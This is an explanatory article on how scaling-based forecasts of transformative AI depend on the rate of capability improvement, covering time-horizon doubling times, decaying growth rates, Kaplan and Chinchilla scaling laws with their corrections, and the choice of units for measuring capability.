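# The rate of capability improvement in scaling-based forecasts of transformative AI

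## Why a forecast date depends on the rate of improvement

A scaling-based forecast of transformative AI is an estimate of when AI will change the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters project how fast the resources behind AI systems will grow and how much more the systems will be able to do as a result. They call the estimate a timeline and usually state it as a probability distribution over years.

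These forecasts centre on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that use a model's training compute, size and amount of training data to predict its average error in guessing the next piece of text. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that compute-centric models now give central estimates in the 2030s for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

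A scaling law relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. Forecasters can use it to predict that a model trained with a hundred times the compute will make smaller errors, but not whether anyone will train that model in 2028 or 2038, or what it will be able to do in an office or a laboratory. To estimate a date, they also need to know how fast training compute and capabilities will increase.

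### From inputs to a date

The chain starts with training compute and better methods that let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data since some base year. If a developer uses four times as many operations, and new methods make each operation worth three of the old ones, effective compute rises twelvefold.

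Next comes a measure of capability. Many recent forecasts use the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write this part of the chain as

Y = F(A·C)

where C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, Y is the time horizon, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into horizon. The forecaster then picks a threshold, the value of Y at which the milestone arrives, and reads off the date at which the projected curve crosses it.

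If the horizon grows exponentially, it doubles in a constant length of time, the doubling time. The distance to the threshold is then a number of doublings, D = log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon), and the date follows from a division:

years to the threshold = D ÷ r

where r is the number of doublings per year, or 12 divided by the doubling time in months.

Suppose today's best model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and the milestone needs 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Seven doublings take 16 hours to 2,048, so D is seven. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the long trend since 2019, so seven doublings would take 49 months, or 4.1 years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 3.6 months, which shortens this to 25 months, or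 2.1 years. Counting from December 2026, the milestone arrives at the start of 2031 at the slower pace and at the start of 2029 at the faster one. Both forecasts assume the same direction of progress, state of the art and definition of the milestone, and differ only in the doubling time.

Forecasters can get the direction right and the rate wrong. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Going from five hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and the new model had already covered 1.3 of them.

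### When the rate itself falls

The division above assumes that r stays constant. Let it shrink instead by a fixed proportion each year:

r(t) = r₀·exp(−δt)

Here r₀ is today's rate, t is time in years and δ sets how fast the rate decays. Adding up the doublings from now until time t gives

N(t) = (r₀/δ)·(1 − exp(−δt))

As t grows, the exponential term goes to zero and N(t) approaches r₀/δ. That is all the progress there will ever be. Capability rises every year, forever, and still never gets past r₀/δ doublings from where it started. If the threshold lies closer than that, setting N(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the waiting time:

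T = −(1/δ)·ln(1 − δD/r₀)

If it lies further away, the logarithm has no real value and there is no date.

At the faster of the two starting rates, 3.33 doublings a year, the same seven doublings take 2.1 years if the rate stays constant. With δ = 0.3, the rate falls by 26% a year, the reachable total is 11.1 doublings, and the threshold comes after 3.3 years. With δ = 0.5, the rate falls by 39% a year and the total is 6.7 doublings, so the horizon approaches roughly 1,600 hours and never reaches 2,000. The threshold is reached only if δ is below r₀/D, which is 0.48 here. The wait becomes very long as δ nears that limit, and is already 6.4 years at δ = 0.45. A slower starting rate lowers the limit, so at the seven-month doubling time, a δ of 0.3 is enough to prevent the threshold from ever being reached.

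After a year, it would still be hard to tell which of these worlds we were in. The horizon would be about 118 hours with decay at 0.3 and about 99 hours with decay at 0.5. A difference of about a fifth is hard to detect when measurements are as uncertain as the one Cotra quotes for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Yet the curve with decay at 0.3 reaches the milestone before the spring of 2030, while the other never does.

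The hard ceiling comes from exponential decay, and other kinds of slowdown need not have one. Suppose the rate instead falls as r₀/(1 + δt), which at first declines as steeply as exponential decay but then flattens. The total becomes (r₀/δ)·ln(1 + δt), which has no upper limit, and with δ = 0.5 the seven doublings take 3.7 years. A forecaster who expects progress to slow must therefore also estimate the shape of the slowdown, and there is little data for doing so. If the rate *grows* by a continuous 0.3 a year, perhaps because AI systems take over part of the research, the seven doublings take 1.6 years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the general point that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can become dramatic differences in when things happen.

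### Three meanings of "slowing"

People who say that AI progress is slowing, or that returns are diminishing, may mean that each unit of compute yields less, that the inputs are growing less quickly, or that research is getting harder. These are separate claims, and only some of them push the date back. An equation from Whitfill and colleagues keeps them apart:

growth of the horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of the algorithmic multiplier)

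The factor γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by one percent.

Capability can improve at a steady rate even as each additional unit of compute adds less, though people often mistake these diminishing returns for a forecast of slower progress. Suppose a capability score rises by one point each time compute grows tenfold. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations adds one point, and the next point takes ten times as many additional operations. But a developer whose compute grows tenfold every two years still gains one point every two years. In symbols, if the score is k·ln C and compute C grows as C₀·exp(gt), the score is k·ln C₀ + kgt, which rises linearly with time because the logarithm cancels the exponential.

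*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on a single scale. On that scale, frontier models' scores have risen in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This trend is consistent with steeply diminishing returns to compute, as long as compute keeps multiplying, but it doesn't prove that compute is the cause. As the paper notes, simply extrapolating the trend also leaves out whatever drives it.

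The time horizon can grow exponentially when a score grows only linearly. If F is a power law, γ is constant, and every doubling of the horizon requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, so each doubling takes a larger absolute increase than the last. If effective compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Diminishing returns delay the forecast date only if they are worse than the forecast's curve assumes, for instance if γ falls as models get larger.

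Slower growth in inputs directly makes the forecast date later. If compute goes from tripling every year to doubling every year, progress per year falls even though every scaling law still holds. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) links compute and algorithms even more closely. In that model, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them, and if compute stops growing, capability eventually stagnates, however good the algorithms get.

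Falling productivity of research means that each further improvement in methods takes more work than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β, so the better the algorithms already are, the more experiments the next one percent improvement takes. If E grows exponentially, progress can be steady here too, with the growth rate of A settling at λ/β times that of E. If E stays flat, the growth rate of A falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. This is the gentler kind of decay, in which A has no ceiling but each doubling takes longer than the last.

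Two of the three kinds of slowing can continue for years without changing the rate at which capability improves over time, provided that inputs keep growing exponentially. The forecast date is therefore most sensitive to the growth of inputs. If that growth falters, the diminishing returns it had been offsetting will show up in the rate of improvement all at once.

### The distance is uncertain too

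The seven doublings in the example were a stipulation. A real forecaster has to estimate both the present horizon and the threshold.

The present horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in some of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

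*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a far larger gap. It compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Accepting a factor of 33, or five doublings, would add a year and a half to the forecast at the fast rate and almost three years at the slow one. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Accepting both findings would lower r as well as raise D.

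Counting in doublings also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found on 228 tasks that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The threshold is largely a matter of judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. For broader milestones, the choice of threshold can shift the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full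 automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

The date formula divides distance by rate, so errors in the two multiply. The table gives the years to a threshold for three distances from a 16-hour start, first at two constant rates and then with the faster rate decaying.

| Distance | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months at first, δ = 0.3 | 3.6 months at first, δ = 0.5 |
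|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings (about 500 hours) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 doublings (about 2,000 hours) | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | never |
| 9 doublings (about 8,000 hours) | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.5 | never |

At constant rates, uncertainty about the distance alone changes the wait by a factor of 1.8, and uncertainty about the rate alone changes it by a factor of 1.9. Together they change it by a factor of 3.5, from 1.5 years to 5.3. The range widens further if the rate decays. Two extra doublings beyond the seventh take about seven months at the constant fast rate, but more than two years when δ is 0.3. Starting from the 2.1-year case, halving the rate adds 2.1 years to the wait, while doubling it removes only about one year, so equal uncertainty in both directions about the rate produces a long tail of late dates.

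Forecasters often revise the remaining distance and the rate of improvement at the same time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the 80% horizon required for automated coding from three years to one. The shorter requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or almost nine months at the old pace, and the faster pace cuts the time needed for the remaining doublings by 27%. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR reported in November on the pace of research at the AI company Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shortened the expected time to full automation of AI research because AI was already better at the work than Davidson had realised and was improving faster.

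## What scaling laws say about returns to compute and data

A forecaster's estimate of the gain from another tenfold increase in compute depends on a curve fitted to past training runs. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measure how well each predicts text it has not seen. They then fit a formula to these measurements and use it to estimate the result of a run too expensive to try as an experiment.

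Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

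The accuracy of a measured scaling law depends on the quality of the training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after searching over settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. No law was visible when they used the best of four settings at each scale, and they needed to search 256 to get an accurate one.

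### How to split compute between size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each input when the others were plentiful: as N^−0.076 in parameters, D^−0.095 in tokens and C^−0.050 in efficiently allocated compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponents are small, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the result was influential because of its range. The same power law held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use cheap models to predict the loss of expensive ones.

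Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team concluded that most extra compute should go into model size, with N growing as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice, and for the next two years they trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

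Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. Second, they varied model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, so parameters and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under Kaplan's exponent and about 32 times larger under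 Hoffmann's.

The disagreement came mostly from differences in method. Developers normally lower the learning rate during a run. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues cite later work that traced the disagreement to how each team counted parameters, warmed up the learning rate and tuned small models.

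To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text than the ratio suggests because small models are cheaper to run.

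### The loss formula

The formula in Hoffmann's third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for having finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Increasing only one input leaves the other's penalty unchanged, so a shortage of fresh text could matter however much compute there is.

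The best split of a compute budget minimises the reducible loss while holding C = 6ND fixed. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion to each other. Solving for each input gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either back into its penalty term gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

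Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the compute exponent 0.154. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30% (10^−0.154 = 0.70), and halving the loss takes about 90 times more compute (2^(1/0.154)). Calculating the two penalties separately gives the same result, since halving the parameter penalty takes 7.7 times more parameters and halving the data penalty takes 11.9 times more tokens, for a product of 91.

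Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's fit was wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in one of the original figures, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The team also printed β as 0.28 rather than 0.2849, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit is consistent with the 20 used for Chinchilla.

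The table below gives Hoffmann's constants before rounding, the corrected constants, and the results that follow from each set. The last two rows assume the best split of compute between model size and training data, starting from Chinchilla's compute budget.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
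| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Loss at Chinchilla's budget | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 1,000 times that budget | 1.77 | 1.86 |

The correction nearly halves the compute needed to halve the reducible loss, bringing it down to 49 times the starting amount. If compute grew fourfold a year, reaching that level would take 2.8 years instead of 3.2. The corrected multiple is uncertain because each exponent has a standard error of 0.02. Raising both exponents by that amount lowers the multiple to about 40, while lowering both raises it to about 60.

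With the corrected constants, the formula implies that a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about 43% of its compute by splitting that compute optimally between model size and training data. This improvement in method would have been equivalent to more than doubling the compute.

### The floor that nobody has measured

E is hard to estimate because every real training run has a loss above it. Researchers have to infer it from how the loss curve bends, and over a limited range, a curve with a higher E and larger exponents looks much like one with a lower E and smaller exponents. The corrected fit in the table has a higher E and larger exponents than the original, but their predictions are within 3% of each other at Chinchilla's budget. With about 47 times that compute, however, the original formula predicts a loss below 1.817, which is the lower limit under the corrected formula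 for any amount of compute.

An error in E matters more the further one extrapolates. On the corrected fit, the reducible loss is 0.157 nats at Chinchilla's compute budget and 0.046 nats at a thousand times that budget. An error of one standard error in E, 0.03 nats, is about a fifth of the reducible loss at the first budget and two thirds at the second. An error in the compute exponent instead multiplies the predicted reducible loss by a factor that grows with the extrapolation. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the prediction is off by 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and by 7% after a thousandfold increase.

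Kaplan's equations had no constant term E, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off somewhere. They calculated that their own laws would contradict each other at roughly 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The contradiction arose largely because data grew so slowly under their recommended split. If data grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann's team later recommended, the loss under Kaplan's data law falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of the compute law, and the two laws conflict only at a far larger scale.

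### Extrapolating past the data

The best recent evidence that the laws hold at larger scale is a forecast that the open-source project Marin registered before the result was known. Marin fitted a law to small models and used it to predict the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ operations. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. If the loss followed a curve like the corrected Chinchilla one, that error would be equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 10%.

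Even after a success like this, other curves may fit the same data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Reaching the same loss took 14 to 146 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic, depending on the dataset. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a difference of 1.9 to 3.6 years.

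Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible ones. Better software won't remove all of it. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed 75-fold. These are extremes, and most acceptable fits lie between them, but a forecaster who reports only one curve leaves out this uncertainty.

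The formula may also have the wrong shape. By simply adding the two penalties, it assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. They raised the sum of the penalties to a power k, a single extra constant:

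L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On their own grid of runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second grid, it cut the error at that distance only from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the compute used for frontier models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, argue that the best split between parameters and tokens changes with scale, because different kinds of text have different exponents and the slowest to learn come to dominate.

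More drastic departures are possible. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the input being scaled, a is the limit y approaches, and b sets the starting height. The slope on logarithmic axes is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break happens around x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. When tested against four simpler curves on held-out larger scales, this form extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks.

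The extra flexibility helps mainly when the data already show signs of the break. When x is a tenth of d and f = 0.25, (x/d)^(1/f) is only 0.0001, so the last factor is practically 1 and no realistic experiment at that scale could detect the coming break. The break could still have a large effect. If the compute exponent fell from 0.178 to half that, halving the reducible loss would take about 2,400 times as much compute instead of 49 times. A smooth record is therefore good evidence about the next tenfold increase in scale, but much weaker evidence about the fourth.

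### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have misread the smoothness of these curves as good news. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he inverts Kaplan's exponent of 0.050. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, then compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. Ord adds that better algorithms usually reduce the compute needed for each improvement without changing the exponent, so the next improvement still requires just as large a proportional increase in compute.

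The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on which loss is halved. Halving the total loss takes a million times more compute under Kaplan's law, while halving the reducible loss takes 49 times more under the corrected Chinchilla fit. Under that same fit, halving Chinchilla's total loss is impossible, because half of 1.97 is well below E, the irreducible loss. None of these halvings is the natural unit of intelligence. By Ord's figures, each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times more compute, which would roughly halve the reducible loss if developers used it well. Ord treats that multiplier as a sign of poor returns, but someone impressed by the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 might consider two such halvings well worth the compute.

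Defenders of scaling reply that small falls in loss have come with large gains in ability. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives a mathematical reason to take small falls seriously. Lowering the loss by ΔL per word makes a text of n words e^(nΔL) times more probable. For 1,000 words and a fall of 0.05 nats, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. Tiny differences per word can therefore reflect real differences in how well a model handles a long text, although this factor doesn't measure how much more useful the model is.

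The comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla is better evidence. Chinchilla's loss should be 1.3% lower than Gopher's on the corrected formula. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an improvement from 60.0% to 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, so Chinchilla made about a fifth fewer errors. Forecasters had expected the best model to score 63.4% in June 2023, more than a year later. However, the reducible loss fell by 14% on the same formula, which makes the gain look much less surprising. This is also only one pair of models, and they differed somewhat in optimiser and mix of training text.

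Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive, and that the practical and financial value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures do. A company might sensibly pay for a 70-fold increase in compute if the new system could do work that the old one couldn't. The remaining disagreement is about how much those abilities are worth and how long developers can keep paying for them. The scaling laws have included diminishing returns in the plain sense from the start, and *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on Gwern Branwen's website, reserves the term for results worse than the known power laws predict.

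For a given architecture, training method and kind of text, scaling laws give developers a good way to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and a reasonable estimate of the next run's loss. If a developer publishes the loss, outsiders can also use the laws to tell whether the run did worse than expected. However, a new training method can change the laws' constants.

Scaling laws don't determine whether steady growth in compute brings steady progress in ability. Progress is steady if ability rises by the same amount each time the reducible loss halves. If ability instead rises in proportion to the fall in loss, and compute grows fourfold a year, each year brings 22% less progress than the last, which is the decaying rate from the forecasting example with δ at about 0.25. Finding out which relationship holds would require measuring what models can do at each level of loss.

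## How capability is measured, and why the unit matters

A forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving, or whether the pace has changed, needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to say that a room is warming by two degrees an hour, or that the warming has slowed. Finishing positions in a race don't show whether the leaders are pulling away, because the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by ten minutes.

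Gregory Lewis, whom Drew Nguyen and Fithian list among the critics of the time horizon in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, argued that August that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. A test score reflects some ability, such as answering maths questions, and that ability is related to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Loose relationships are enough for ranking. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. A claim about amounts or speeds needs both relationships to be nearly exact, and Lewis finds that none of the usual AI measures meets this requirement. If that is right, the question of whether progress sped up in 2024 may have no definite answer.

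To forecast when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster needs only a unit in which past progress has been regular and the milestone's position on that scale. This doesn't have to be the true unit of capability, if there is one, because changing the unit doesn't change the date. If a capability curve crosses a threshold in March 2029, the logarithm of the curve crosses the logarithm of the threshold in the same month, and the same is true of any other rescaling that keeps the models in the same order.

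Human working time is a reasonable candidate for the unit. Employers buy labour by the hour, so a threshold such as a month of work has a practical meaning. *interpreting the metr time horizons post* adds that ordinary benchmarks are of little use for long forecasts, because nobody has yet built the tests that will challenge the models of 2035, whereas task length allows comparisons across different tests. Lewis accepts part of this, and considers economic measures, such as unemployment or what customers will pay, the least bad. Lewis also thinks the best way to argue about AI in general is to argue about specific outcomes. The remaining objection is that extending a trend assumes the next stretch of the scale will behave like the last one.

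### One series of models in three units

Suppose a company releases one model a year for five years, with 50% time horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours. Suppose also that a benchmark has only one-hour tasks, and that a model's odds of success on it double whenever its horizon doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon then has even odds and scores 50%, while a model with a four-hour horizon has odds of four to one and scores 80%.

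| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 6 | 94% |
| 5 | 64 hours | 8 | 98% |

Progress is accelerating sharply when measured in hours, with the last year adding three times as much as all the years before it. It is steady when measured in doublings, at two a year. It appears to be running down on the benchmark, where the yearly gains are 30, 30, 14 and 4 points.

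If the milestone is a horizon of 256 hours, a forecaster who extends the doublings will expect it in one year, while one who assumes that each year will add 48 hours, as the last one did, will expect it in four. The benchmark is almost useless for forecasting the milestone, since a model that reached it would score only about one point more than the fifth model. Doublings are the best guide to the next year because a straight line fits all five models when capability is measured that way. This fit is a reason to trust the trend, but it isn't evidence that doublings are the real unit of capability.

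Lewis makes the same point with real models. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the figure discussed in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, got about 12 hours. If hours measured capability directly, this one version change would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential gains in task length. The exponential trend would then reflect how long hard tasks take people at least as much as it reflects AI.

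### Pretraining loss

Loss has a well-defined unit and scaling laws predict it well, but it is hard to connect to anything else. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which psychologists can measure in milliseconds and which correlates with intelligence, although halving a person's reaction time would not make them twice as intelligent.

To make loss useful, researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores from it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why this has so often failed. It covers five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and traces how the models' probabilities become scores on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.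 The tester then compares that probability with those of the other listed answers, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest.

Schaeffer's team checked how closely the score tracked training compute at each stage of its calculation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed answers reduced that share to 40%, and converting them to right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which gives credit for near misses, didn't restore the correlation.

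A multiple-choice score is hard to predict from the loss on the right answer because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.20, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, at 0.92 nats against 1.20, but only the small model gets the question right. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need a scaling law for the probabilities of the wrong answers.

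More recent work is more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out loss altogether and fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2% of the score. When they instead predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, the error was between 6% and 7%, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. The direct law was off by 0.6% on a set of science questions and by 13% on a set of programming problems.

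The two results are compatible. Schaeffer's team looked at individual questions, where the wrong answer a model rates most likely can change from one model size to the next, and much of that noise averages out over a whole benchmark. But 6.7 times the compute is only about 16 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. The law also depends on the training text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. They also tested models straight after pretraining, whereas developers now add a great deal of further training that can change the scores.

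### Floors, ceilings and S-shaped scores

A benchmark score is simple to read, but it separates models only in the middle of its range. At the bottom, a model that guesses among four answers gets 25%. Researchers can subtract the effect of guessing with

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

so that a raw score of 40% on such a test becomes 20%. This puts the floor at zero without revealing anything about the models on it, one of which may be on the verge of solving the problems while another is nowhere near. At the top, no score can exceed 100%, and the practical limit is often lower because some questions are ambiguous or have errors in the answer key.

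Between floor and ceiling, many scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. The equation from Krajewski's team produces such a curve. If the first model scores 5% on a benchmark and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, the next five tenfold increases will raise the score to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%. The gain per step rises from 17 points to 25, then falls to 22, 14 and 8. Someone who saw only the first three scores would probably conclude that progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last three that it was slowing, although the same law produced all six.

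The value of a percentage point also depends on the job. In some jobs, such as driving, a system that is right 90% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in the last few percentage points. In others, such as searching for new proofs, a 5% success rate could be extremely valuable if people can easily check which attempts succeeded. A rate of progress in percentage points can therefore be a poor guide to progress towards a milestone, even far from the floor and ceiling.

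### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To get around the limits of a single test, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Forecasters can use the index to compare models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out the method, which comes from item-response theory, the statistics used in many school and aptitude tests.

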